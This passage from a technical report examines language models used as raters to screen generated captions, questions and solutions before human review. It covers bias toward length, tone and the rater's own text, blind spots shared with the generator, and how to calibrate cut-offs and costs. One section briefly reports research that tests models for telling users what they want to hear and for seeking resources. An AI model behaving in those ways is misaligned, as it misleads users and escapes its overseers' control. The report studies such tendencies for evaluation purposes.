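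In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, Shen (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 292 attempts by older software tools to resolve merge conflicts, which arise when two programmers change the same lines of code in incompatible ways. The model accepted 117 of the 181 solutions that existing human labels marked as good and none of the 111 marked as bad. The model could see the programmer's own solution and tended to reject acceptable solutions that differed from it. In some cases, the records for the tool and the programmer also covered different amounts of code, which could make a good solution look wrong.

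This table puts the five projects together, with good outputs as the positive class:

| Filter | Who decided what was good | Good among kept | Good among discarded | s | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Lee, facts | Mostly one researcher per text | 93% | 43% | depends on q | depends on q |
| Cho and Lee, questions | Mostly one researcher per text | 90% | 49% | depends on q | depends on q |
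| Chang and colleagues | Majority of three annotators | 85% | 48% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Rassin and colleagues | Majority of three crowd workers | 95% | 16% | depends on q | depends on q |
| Richardson and colleagues | Two annotators, both accepting | 90–94% | 44–48% | 0.69–0.72 | 0.11–0.18 |
| Shen | Existing human labels | 100% | 37% | 0.65 | 0 |

Richardson and colleagues' row gives ranges because the paper reports each annotator's agreement with the filter separately.

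The share of a filter's discards that are good depends on the base rate, so it will not always be nearly half. In the three projects where we can calculate the base rate, between 62% and 73% of the texts were good before filtering. With the filter in *PADMÉ* (s = 0.80, f = 0.40), 8% of the discards would be good if 20% of the pool were good, and 75% would be if 90% of the pool were good. If a filter's error rates stay fixed, its discards will include a larger share of good texts as the models that write them improve.

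The zero in Shen's row is also uncertain. With no mistakes on 111 bad solutions, the true false-pass rate could still be as high as 3%, and the rate may not carry over to other texts. Shen later used the same rater on 132 solutions written by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Five of them contained code that a Java parser couldn't read or that declared the same thing twice, and the rater accepted four of the five. A parser finds these errors at almost no cost. It therefore makes sense for a pipeline to run simple programs first, for example to reject captions that are empty, cut off or in the wrong language, and to use the rater only for what a program can't check.

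### Length and fluency

A rater may give a text a high score because it is long or well written, even if it is wrong. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of length in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and put the reworded copy in front of the original list. The new answers were longer but had no new information. GPT-3.5 preferred the longer answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. Current models are stronger than either, so these numbers are out of date, but a researcher can easily repeat the test on any rater by padding 50 good captions with repetition and counting how many scores rise.

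More recent evidence suggests that raters still judge manner more easily than substance. In *PADMÉ*, 25 models scored the two transcripts in each of 1,000 pairs separately. The better transcript got the higher score in 79.5% of pairs that differed in friendliness, but in only 67.9% of pairs that differed in whether the agent had solved the customer's problem. Some strong models had a much larger gap:

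| Rater | Friendliness | Solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 49% |

Chang and colleagues counted ties as mistakes, so the low figures partly reflect cases where a model gave both transcripts the same score. A tie is still a failure for a filter, because any cut-off will keep or discard both transcripts even though only one agent solved the problem. A rater can judge tone from the wording, but has to work through what the agent did to tell whether it solved the problem. The result doesn't prove that raters reward a friendly tone when they should be judging accuracy. But if a prompt asks for one overall score, the quality that is easiest to detect is likely to have the most influence on it. This would fit GPT-4o's high relevance ratings for photo captions that mentioned invented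 cars.

The models were also better at spotting poor transcripts than at picking the best, as GPT-4 was with chart captions. They separated bad transcripts from adequate ones 73.2% of the time, and adequate ones from good ones 63.4% of the time.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviews papers on text generation and finds that model raters track overall quality, but that their agreement with people drops sharply on specific criteria such as fluency. A rater can therefore be influenced by style and still disagree with people about which style is good.

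One remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate prompt, so that good style can't make up for a false statement. Cho and Lee tested this on a ranking task. GPT-5 Nano ranked the sentences of 100 long Wikipedia passages by how useful they would be for writing questions, and Cho and Lee measured how close to the top it put the sentences that people had marked as important. The measure, NDCG@3, runs from 0 to 1 and looks at the top three places:

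| Method | NDCG@3 |
|---|---|
| One prompt, no criteria listed | 0.352 |
| One prompt listing five criteria, combined by rank | 0.419 |
| Five prompts, one per criterion, scores averaged | 0.391 |
| Five prompts, one per criterion, combined by rank | 0.463 |

Combining by rank scores each sentence by adding up 1 divided by its rank on each criterion. A sentence ranked first, second and fourth on three criteria would get 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. Separate prompts beat a joint prompt, but only when their results were combined this way. Averaging the scores lost most of the benefit, probably because a 4 on one criterion doesn't mean the same as a 4 on another.

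This method can't be used directly as a filter, because a text's rank depends on the other texts in the batch, and a whole batch may be good or bad. A filter can still use the separate prompts, with a cut-off for each criterion. The cut-offs on minor criteria should be low, because every check that can reject a text adds wrong discards, as the five checks on the search questions did.

A labelled sample is also enough to test a filter for length bias, without any new experiment. Among the texts that people accepted, if those the filter discarded are much shorter on average than those it kept, the filter is probably selecting for length.

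### The rater's own text

Models also tend to favour text written by themselves or related models. This is hard to measure because a strong model's text may deserve a higher score. If GPT-5 gives its own answers an average of 8 and another model's answers an average of 7, the gap may come from bias or from better answers.

To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with trusted reference judgements of the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) instead uses a statistical model that controls for quality. It found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own text higher than its quality justified. Two weaker Claude models had almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own text too low. Claude and GPT models also gave higher scores to text by other models from the same company.

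The most recent measurement comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions. It compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside models give the same answer. Because the text is the same, the difference in rank is the bias. If a model ranks its own answer second on average and the outside models rank it third, the bias is one place. Every model in the study ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside models did.

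Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. The models didn't know whose text they were reading, so the study describes the effect as an affinity for text like their own. Most screening prompts never name the writer anyway, so this safeguard wouldn't improve them. Detailed rubrics don't seem to solve the problem either. The study cites earlier work in which the preference persisted even with fully objective criteria.

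Raters' bias toward their own model family isn't always large. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three large open models compared feedback written by smaller models, including one from each rater's own family. Gemma chose the smaller Gemma's feedback 3.8 percentage points more often than the other raters did. Llama chose the smaller Llama's 2.6 points more often, and Qwen chose the smaller Qwen's 2.8 points less often. Together with the results for Llama 3 8B, these figures suggest checking each rater for bias rather than assuming it.

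The harm from a rater's preference for its own model family depends on how many models wrote the texts. If one model wrote them all, the preference adds a constant to every score, which a higher cut-off corrects. If several models wrote them, the preference raises only some of the scores, so the filter keeps too many texts from the rater's own family and too few from the others. A single cut-off can't correct both errors.

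The simplest remedy is to use a rater from a different company, as Shen deliberately did, but this may not remove the whole effect. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models favour text from models that behave similarly to them, whether or not they come from the same family. The study also records how predictable each text is to the rater, to test whether familiarity explains the preference.

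### Errors that the writer and the rater share

A more serious problem arises if the model that writes a text and the model that rates it make the same mistakes. For example, a model that misreads a symbol for error rate as accuracy will write captions with that mistake, and a related model that misreads it the same way will rate them as correct. This can happen even if the rater doesn't favour its family's style.

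Moving the cut-off can't separate good captions from bad ones whose mistakes the rater shares. Suppose that 60 of the 600 bad captions in a pool of 1,000 contain such a mistake. They will score as high as the good captions, so a cut-off that removes them will remove good captions too. These are also the mistakes that human reviewers most need to catch, because everything else in the caption looks right.

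The checked cases don't show how often a filter shares blind spots with the model that wrote the text. Cho and Lee used GPT-5 to write questions and GPT-5 Nano to filter them, and 10% of the questions that passed were bad, but they didn't also run a rater from another company. In *PADMÉ*, both filtering models had also produced some of the transcripts. A researcher could test this cheaply by using a related model and an unrelated one to score texts that reviewers have already judged. If the related model passes many more of the bad texts while keeping about the same share of good ones, it shares blind spots with the model that wrote them.

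### Panels of raters

Several raters together can correct one another's mistakes if those mistakes differ. Suppose three raters each keep 85% of good texts and 30% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. The effect depends on how the pipeline combines their votes:

| Keep the text if | s | f |
|---|---|---|
| All three would keep it | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| At least two would keep it | 0.94 | 0.22 |
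| At least one would keep it | 0.997 | 0.66 |

The majority vote lowers both error rates. Requiring all three votes removes nearly all the bad texts but also discards 39% of the good ones. *PADMÉ* likewise requires unanimity, but with two raters. Since reviewers will read everything that passes, a majority vote usually suits a pre-filter better than requiring unanimity.

Real raters' errors are not independent, so a panel of three will gain less than it would if they were. If all three raters miss the same kinds of faults, they will pass the same bad texts, and the panel will add cost without catching more of them. The raters should therefore come from different companies, and at most one should be related to the model that wrote the texts.

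Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three raters built on different models cut the deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. Their "deviation" appears to be a rater's average bias across all sentences. Moving the cut-off can also correct this bias, so a filter may gain less than these figures suggest. A better reason to use a panel is that different models disagree about hard cases. On the 47 exam answers that divided their raters the most, two raters that differed only in the model gave opposite verdicts 36.5% of the time. A third vote can help when one of the two is right.

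A pipeline can use disagreement between model raters without settling it by vote. It can keep the texts that all the raters accept, discard those that all reject, and send the rest to people. This protects good texts that a single strict model would discard, but people have more to read.

### Model-written tests in AI safety

An early large-scale use of this method came from AI safety research. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had language models write questions to test models for worrying tendencies, such as telling users what they want to hear or seeking resources. They then had a model filter the questions, which produced 154 sets. Crowd workers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

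This is good evidence that the questions the filter kept were sound, but the figure leaves out any good questions the filter discarded, perhaps because they tested a tendency in an unusual way. A set of questions can therefore be nearly free of errors and still cover only a narrow part of a behaviour.

*PADMÉ* is a similar, later study, but it tests the models that grade agents rather than looking for dangerous behaviour. Its labels were right in 85% of the pairs that passed the filter, which looks worse than the 2022 result. Chang and colleagues also had people judge the pairs that the filter would discard, and found that it lost a fifth of the good ones.

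### How often does anyone check?

Few projects check their raters against human judgement. Yang and colleagues used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers at four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 that generated open-ended text. The share of papers that used a model as a rater rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking the share that used human evaluation, which was 43%. Fewer than 8% of papers compared their rater with human judgement.

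Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite the last figure as a share of the studies that used a model rater, but it appears to be a share of all 3,334 papers, many of which never used one. A fairer estimate comes from 2025, when 46% of papers used a model rater and 16% validated it against people, or about a third of those that used one. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers, matching human annotators on 88.9% of a sample of 90. Still, the low rate of validation supports the argument of *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) that researchers adopted model raters too early.

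A project may check its rater against experts and still learn little about how well it filters. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model score generated tasks from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including clarity and whether the task has a unique answer, and removed any task that scored below 3 on any of them. To validate the rater, two experts scored 20 tasks, and the rater's weighted kappa with them was 0.89 and 0.88. That agreement is high, but it doesn't show how often the rater put a task on the wrong side of the cut-off.

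Twenty tasks are too few to measure wrong discards. If ten of them were good and the rater kept all ten, its true wrong-discard rate could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 good tasks with no wrong discards.

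## How should the cut-off be set?

The safest way to set a cut-off is to decide what share of good texts the filter may lose, then find the highest cut-off that stays within that limit on a sample of human-labelled texts. Many pipelines skip the sample and use a score that looks reasonable.

### Common ways to choose

Several of the filters described so far use a fixed cut-off score. The organisers of the SciCap competition dropped captions below 5 out of 6, and Wang and colleagues removed tasks that scored below 3 out of 5 on any of four qualities. How many good texts each rule loses depends on how the rater uses its scale, not just on how strict the cut-off sounds. Measuring that loss requires human labels.

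A pipeline that needs a fixed number of texts can instead keep a top share, such as the best half. This makes the reviewers' workload predictable, but how good a text must be to pass depends on the rest of the batch. If 800 of 1,000 captions are good, keeping the best 500 throws out at least 300 good ones, even with a perfect rater. If only 200 are good, at least 300 of the 500 that reviewers read will be bad.

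Another option is to keep only texts with the maximum score, as *DKL* did with its cut-off of 10 out of 10. In a human check of 100 pairs, this removed about 17 of the 24 ill-formed ones (71%). *DKL* gives no wrong-discard rate, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate. In the first book, people found 18% of a sample ill-formed, and the filter dropped 26% of all pairs. If the filter caught 71% of the ill-formed pairs, they account for only about half of what it dropped. The rest were about one in six of the book's well-formed pairs. The same calculation for the second book gives about one in seven. This loss was acceptable because *DKL* was cleaning a test set and still had plenty of questions left.

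Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Dr-CiK*, adjusted the rater rather than the cut-off score. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents can find documents that help with a forecast. Language models wrote the documents in several steps, each with its own rater. The team judged some outputs from every step by hand, then rewrote each rater's prompt until the rater was at least as strict as the human judges. The pipeline regenerated any output that failed until a new version passed.

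Wrongly discarding a good version does little harm in this design because the pipeline tries again. The danger is accepting bad versions of texts that the generator rarely gets right. Suppose it writes a good version of a difficult document only 5% of the time, and the rater keeps 80% of good versions and 10% of bad ones. Each attempt then has a 4% chance of producing a good version that passes and a 9.5% chance of producing a bad one that does, so about 70% of accepted versions are bad. Tang and colleagues followed the retry loop with further checks, including a final audit by a model, and had human experts repair the problems it flagged.

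### A worked example

Suppose that reviewers have labelled 200 captions, 100 good and 100 bad, and that a rater has scored them from 1 to 5:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good captions | 1 | 4 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| Bad captions | 30 | 25 | 25 | 12 | 8 |

These 200 captions are the *calibration sample*. Each possible cut-off gives a retention of good outputs (s), a false-pass rate (f) and a number of captions to review:

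| Cut-off | s | f | Captions to review | Reviews per good caption kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 100% | 100% | 200 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 99% | 70% | 169 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 95% | 45% | 140 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 100 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 30% | 8% | 38 | 1.27 |

A cut-off of 5 is a poor choice here. It loses 70% of the good captions, and reviewers still read slightly more captions per good one than with a cut-off of 4. Keeping only captions with the maximum score helps only if a larger share of them are good than of those scored one point lower, and here 79% of the 5s are good, compared with 81% of the 4s.

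Matching the reviewers' rejection rate isn't enough. The cut-off of 4 rejects 100 of the 200 captions, as many as the reviewers would, but 20 of the captions it rejects are good and 20 of those it keeps are bad.

The choice between 3 and 4 is harder. Lowering the cut-off from 4 to 3 adds 40 captions to the reviewers' pile, and 15 of them are good. That is 2.67 reviews for each extra good caption, compared with 2.00 for unfiltered captions. If new captions cost almost nothing, keeping the cut-off at 4 and generating more captions would be more efficient. The lower cut-off makes sense if good captions are scarce, or if the 15 differ from the other good ones in a way that matters, for example because they describe the hardest charts. The best cut-off also depends on the prices of generating, rating and reviewing captions.

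The last column of the table depends on the base rate (p), which is 50% in this sample. For any other pool, the formula is

reviews per good caption kept = 1 + (1 − p)f / (ps)

| Cut-off | 20% of captions good | 50% good | 80% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 1.47 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.06 |

When most captions are good, raising the cut-off from 3 to 4 saves very little reading and still loses another 15% of the good captions. When few are good, the same change saves almost a third of the reviews.

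### A limit on wrong discards

The *one-sided rule* removes as many bad texts as possible while keeping the wrong-discard rate under a fixed limit. For the sample above, it gives a cut-off of 3 with a limit of 5% or 10%, and 4 with a limit of 20%. Youden's J, which weights both errors equally, is 0.50 at a cut-off of 3 and 0.60 at 4, so maximizing it would give a cut-off of 4 regardless of the value of a wrongly discarded caption.

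*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to screening AI-written solutions to mathematical problems before experts read them. Valid solutions to hard research problems are rare, and discarding one may lose a discovery. The objective comes from Neyman and Pearson's 1933 theory of statistical tests, and the formula for reviews per good caption is Nie and colleagues' measure of human effort, rewritten in this report's symbols.

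The rule selects the best cut-off that a rater's scores allow, but it can't make the scores better. To improve them, Nie and colleagues split the rating into two steps, on the theory that checking a specific error is easier than finding one:

1. A model looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter, with the full solution always in view. For each error, it names the faulty step and explains why it might invalidate the solution.
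2. A second prompt takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The model makes this decision 16 times per error.

A solution's score is the largest number of "serious" votes that any one of its suspected errors received, and the filter rejects the solution if its score reaches the cut-off. The voting step protects good solutions, because a long list of suspected errors will include false alarms. Without a similar check, the strict sentence-by-sentence rule for summaries would discard many faithful summaries.

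The study used three sets of solutions with known labels and two fairly weak models, so that the problems would be hard for the raters. It compared the method with a single yes/no verdict on the whole solution and with *voting*, which takes 16 such verdicts and uses the share of rejections as the score. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that the filter left for reviewers when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones. The rater is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI:

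| | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Voting | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| Two-step method | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| Two-step method, trained second step | 10% | 17% | 38% |

Compared with voting, the two-step method cut the number of invalid solutions to review by 52%, 50% and 34%, or 46% on average. Training the second step on labelled errors raised the average to 57%. The headline figure of 46% covers only one of the two models, and the same calculation for the other, GPT-5 mini, gives 35%.

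The 100% entries mean that the single verdict rejected too many valid solutions, so the only way to stay within the limit was to let everything through. This happened in 10 of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and limit (0%, 5% or 10%). A single yes/no verdict has a fixed retention rate and false-pass rate, so there is no cut-off to adjust if retention is too low. Counting the rejections across 16 votes gives a scale from 0 to 16 on which a cut-off can be set. Going from 16 to 64 votes left the results on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval almost unchanged, because extra votes only give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a solution.

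Nobody has shown that the two-step method works for captions or summaries. It could in principle, because it is easier to check whether the error falls in the caption but rises in the paragraph than to check whether the caption is good. The method also uses many tokens, about 187,000 per solution on Hard2Verify, although a caption is much shorter than a proof and would not need to be split.

### How far to trust a small sample

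FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid solutions, so a filter that meets the 5% limit can reject at most one of them. A filter that rejects one could still have a true wrong-discard rate as high as 13%.

That number is a *Clopper–Pearson bound*, the highest error rate still compatible with a sample. In the worked example, a cut-off of 3 discarded 5 of the 100 good captions. If the true wrong-discard rate were 10%, a sample of 100 good captions would show five or fewer wrong discards 5.8% of the time. If it were 11%, this would happen 3.0% of the time. The chance falls to 5% at a true rate of 10.2%, so 10.2% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. Over many samples, a bound calculated this way will be below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

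The bound gets closer to the observed rate as the sample grows. Each row here has an observed wrong-discard rate of 5%:

| Good captions in the sample | Wrong discards | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 21.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 200 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 500 | 25 | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.3% |

If the filter discards none of n good texts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of wrong discards is about 3/n, or 3% for 100 texts. Only good texts count towards n, so if 20% of the pool is good, reviewers have to label about 500 texts to find 100 good ones. The sample must also come from the unfiltered pool.

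The filter's owner therefore has to decide whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the bound. In the worked example, a cut-off of 3 meets a 5% limit on the observed rate. If the bound must stay under 5%, the filter can lose no more than one good caption in 100, so the cut-off drops to 2 and reviewers read 1.71 captions per good one instead of 1.47. Labelling more captions may justify the higher cut-off, but the bound wouldn't fall below 5% even with 1,000 good captions if the filter wrongly discarded 50 of them.

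Nie and colleagues chose the cut-offs for their main results on the same solutions they used for evaluation. In a separate test on Putnam problems, they set the cut-offs on 100 other valid solutions and accepted a 10% risk of exceeding the limit on wrong rejections. A 5% limit allowed one wrong rejection among the 100. Voting could no longer reject anything, because at least two of the valid solutions had received 16 rejections out of 16. The two-step method still removed 45 of 58 invalid solutions and wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid ones. With a 10% limit, voting removed 17 of the 58 invalid solutions and the two-step method removed 47.

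### Trying several filters on one sample

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the filter was fixed before anyone looked at the labels. Someone who tries many filters on the same sample and keeps the best may pick one that did well by chance. Suppose ten prompts each have a true wrong-discard rate just over 10%, so none meets a 10% limit. To pass, a prompt must wrongly discard no more than four of 100 good captions, and each has about a 2.4% chance of doing so. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one prompt passed would be 21%.

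The simplest way to account for trying several prompts is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the accepted risk by the number of prompts tried. With ten prompts and an overall risk of 5%, each prompt has to pass at 0.5%, so it can wrongly reject at most two of 100 good captions. The alternative is to choose the prompt using half of the labelled texts and calculate the bound using the other half.

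Moving the cut-off of a single rater is an exception. A higher cut-off can only lose more good texts, so the owner can start at the lowest one, move up, and stop at the first that fails the test. The owner ends up above the limit only if the lowest cut-off that breaks it passes the test by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The procedure in the Putnam test relies on the same fact.

This shortcut doesn't work for a limit on the share of bad texts among those kept, because raising the cut-off can either raise or lower that share. In the worked example, the share is 20% at a cut-off of 4 and 21% at 5.

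### Methods with guarantees

Some recent methods build such bounds into the rater itself and let it decline to answer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had models decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. The method works in stages:

1. The model gives a verdict, and the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false" show how sure it is.
2. If the uncertainty is low enough, the method accepts the verdict.
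3. Otherwise, it searches the web and asks again with the results in the prompt. A second threshold decides whether to accept the new verdict.
4. If the model is still unsure, the method gives no verdict and marks the answer for human review.

Labelled examples set both thresholds. The method looks for the pair that accepts the most verdicts while the Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of wrong ones stays under a chosen limit. In tests on four sets of 2,000 questions, with half of each set used for calibration, the average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the limit for every judge. Weaker judges simply left more answers undecided. These are the shares of answers that received a verdict when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged answers by the same model:

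| Limit on wrong verdicts | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (easier) | 12% | 63% | 91% | 100% |
| HotpotQA (harder) | 0% | 4% | 49% | 74% |

A tight limit can therefore leave people with nearly all of the work. A small calibration sample has the same effect. On HotpotQA with a 15% limit, 25% of answers received a verdict with 200 labelled examples, 49% with 1,000 and 53% with 1,500.

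The proof assumes a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, so it does not cover the main procedure, which searches through many pairs. With 1,000 calibration examples, there could be as many as a million. Badshah and colleagues therefore also describe a stricter variant with a Bonferroni correction. For a million pairs, the correction would raise the bound for an error-free sample from about 3/n to about 17/n. The measured error rates stayed within the limits without it, which is reassuring but does not guarantee that they always will.

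Another limitation is that the guarantee covers the share of verdicts that are wrong, whereas the error that matters most in a pre-filter is losing good texts. The one-sided rule limits the share of good texts lost. If s and f stay fixed, that share doesn't change with the base rate, but the share of discards that are good rises with it.

The correct labels in these tests came from a small language model that compared each answer with a reference answer. Such a guarantee covers agreement with whatever labels were used for calibration. *Trust or Escalate* (2025), by Jung, Brahman and Choi, suits a pre-filter better in this respect, because its guarantee covers agreement with people. Its method applies to judges that compare two responses, and it passes uncertain comparisons to another judge.

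### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger rater

A filter can use two cut-offs, discarding texts that score below the lower one, keeping those that score above the higher one and treating the middle band separately. If the middle band goes straight to the human reviewers, the result is the same as using only the lower cut-off, since they read everything the filter keeps. The second cut-off saves work only if a stronger model screens the middle band first.

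In the worked example, the filter could discard captions that scored 1 or 2, keep those that scored 4 or 5, and send the 40 that scored 3 to a stronger, more expensive model. If that model keeps 12 of the 15 good captions and 7 of the 25 bad ones, the filter retains 92% of all good captions, and reviewers read 1.29 captions for each good one. A cut-off of 4 gives a similar figure, 1.25, but loses many more good captions. The stronger model rates only a fifth of the captions.

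The assumed accuracy of 75% on the middle band is deliberately modest because these are the hard cases. It matches a result in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which studied JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a label and its probability without any text. On the 3,744 items where JEV was at least 90% confident, it was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra was right 94.4% of the time. On the other 1,106 items, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 75.0%. The paper's scheme accepts JEV's verdict when JEV's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise uses GPT-6 Astra's.

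The right threshold varied widely between tasks. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, the scheme needed no threshold for ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers, where it accepted every verdict and escalated none. For checks of answers against evidence, it needed a threshold of 0.8 and escalated 11%. For a set of hard comparisons that depend on correctness, it needed a threshold of 0.99 and escalated 90%.

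Li, Miao and colleagues also tested how to choose the threshold from a small sample. They wanted the lowest threshold that lost no more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. One rule applied this limit to the measured loss, and the other applied it to a pessimistic estimate, a one-sided 95% bound on the loss. In one task with 100 labelled pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, so it passed the first rule. The pessimistic estimate of its loss was 4.3 points, so the second rule gave a threshold of 0.95 instead. In simulations with about 100 labels, the first rule gave a threshold that lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of cases, and the second did so in about 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of task reduced this to under 1%.

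They then ran the second rule live on 570 new pairs from two tasks where JEV was weak. The scheme matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, while JEV alone reached 76.1%, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee. A careful threshold protects accuracy when the cheap rater is weak, but it loses most of the savings.

This arrangement misses two kinds of mistake. The first is a confident error, which never reaches the stronger model. When the worse of two answers was more elaborately written, 7.9% of JEV's verdicts with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. A polished but false caption could likewise score a 5 and fall outside the middle band. The second is an error that both models make. Of the 75 hard comparisons that JEV judged wrongly, GPT-6 also judged 15 wrongly. Li, Miao and colleagues didn't test human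 review as a final stage.

### When to set the cut-off again

A cut-off is valid only for the generator, rater and prompt that produced the calibration sample. Badshah and colleagues state this as a condition of their guarantee. Changing each of the three can invalidate a cut-off in a different way.

If an update made the rater score every caption in the worked example one point lower, a cut-off of 3 would keep 80 of the good captions instead of 95. Lowering the cut-off to 2 would keep the same captions as before the update. A new prompt can have a similar effect. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the longest prompt tripled the number of right answers that the raters rejected.

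A better generator changes the texts that the filter scores. Suppose it no longer writes the obviously bad captions that scored 1 or 2, while the good captions score as before. A cut-off of 3 would then discard only good captions. The filter would still appear to be working, because it would go on discarding captions.

Recalibrating after a change of rater or prompt costs little because the same captions can be scored again without new human labels. However, reusing the sample many times brings back the problem of lucky passes. A new generator requires new captions and new labels.

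Some changes don't require a new threshold. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later on two of their question sets. Most of the top three results had changed, but the old thresholds still kept the error rate within the limits. Between calibrations, the keep rate, which the pipeline already logs, can serve as a warning sign. If a filter that kept 70% of captions last month keeps 55% today, either the captions or the rater has changed, and finding out which requires a new set of human labels.

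## When does screening save money?

Screening saves money when human review is expensive, many of the texts are bad, and the model can distinguish bad texts from good ones. It can also lose money, because whoever runs the screening has to pay to replace each good text the model discards.

### The cost of one good text

Suppose that it costs c_G to generate a text, c_L to have the model rate it and c_H to have a person review it. Without a filter, the owner pays c_G + c_H for every text, and only a share p of the texts are good:

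cost per good text, unfiltered = (c_G + c_H) / p

With a filter, the owner generates and rates every text but pays reviewers only for the share q that passes. A text reaches the final data only if it is good and the filter keeps it, which is true of a share ps of all texts:

cost per good text, filtered = (c_G + c_L + c_H·q) / (ps)

Screening pays when the second cost is lower than the first. Multiplying both by ps gives c_G + c_L + c_H·q < s·c_G + s·c_H, which rearranges to c_L + (1 − s)c_G < (s − q)c_H. Since q = ps + (1 − p)f, the difference s − q equals (1 − p)(s − f), so the condition is

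c_L + (1 − s)c_G < (1 − p)(s − f)c_H

The left side is the cost the filter adds per generated text, which is the rater's fee plus an allowance for replacing the good texts it discards. The right side is the reviewing cost it saves, which grows with the share of bad texts (1 − p) and with the gap between s and f. If nearly every text is good, the filter can save almost nothing. A filter that picks at random (s = f) never saves money, however cheap it is.

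The gap s − f is Youden's J, but the cut-off with the highest J isn't always the cheapest, because s also appears on the left side. If texts are expensive to generate, a cut-off with a lower J and a higher s can cost less.

### The formula with prices

Take the 200 labelled captions from the worked example on cut-offs, half of them good, and suppose that a review costs $1 and a rating costs 1 cent. The table gives the cost per good caption when it costs 1 cent or $1 to generate one:

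| Captions kept | s | q | Generation costs $0.01 | Generation costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no filter or rater) | 1.00 | 1.00 | $2.02 | $4.00 |
| Score 2 and above | 0.99 | 0.845 | $1.75 | $3.75 |
| Score 3 and above | 0.95 | 0.70 | $1.52 | $3.60 |
| Score 4 and above | 0.80 | 0.50 | $1.30 | $3.78 |
| Score 5 only | 0.30 | 0.19 | $1.40 | $8.00 |

When captions are cheap to generate, a cut-off of 4 is best. The owner pays 52 cents per generated caption (1 cent to generate, 1 cent to rate and an average of 50 cents to review), and 40% of the captions end up in the data, so each good one costs $1.30. When generation costs as much as review, a cut-off of 3 is cheapest, because a cut-off of 4 discards a fifth of the good captions. The two cut-offs cost the same when generation costs about 56 cents per caption.

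A short caption costs far less than a cent to generate, but a hard exam question could cost a dollar if the model reasons at length before writing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so a dollar buys 25,000 tokens.

The condition also gives the base rate of good captions at which screening stops saving money. With cheap generation and a cut-off of 4, screening saves money until 98% of captions are good, although the saving is tiny by then. At 90%, a good caption costs $1.06 with the filter and $1.12 without it. With generation at $1, screening stops saving money once 65% of captions are good if the cut-off is 4, or once 88% are good if it is 3.

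*PADMÉ*'s two-rater filter for pairs of customer-service conversations shows how thin the margin can be in practice. With p at 0.733, s at 0.80 and f at 0.40, the condition becomes

c_L + 0.20·c_G < 0.107·c_H

Even if the raters cost nothing to run, screening with both would save money only if generating a pair cost less than about 53% of what it cost to review one. Each pair takes two complete conversations, so the cost of generation isn't negligible. Reviewers would need 1.36 reviews per correct pair with no filter, 1.19 after the first rater and 1.18 after both, so the second rater barely reduced the reading. With the first rater alone, screening would save money as long as generating a pair cost less than 89% of what it cost to review one.

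### When the pool can't be refilled

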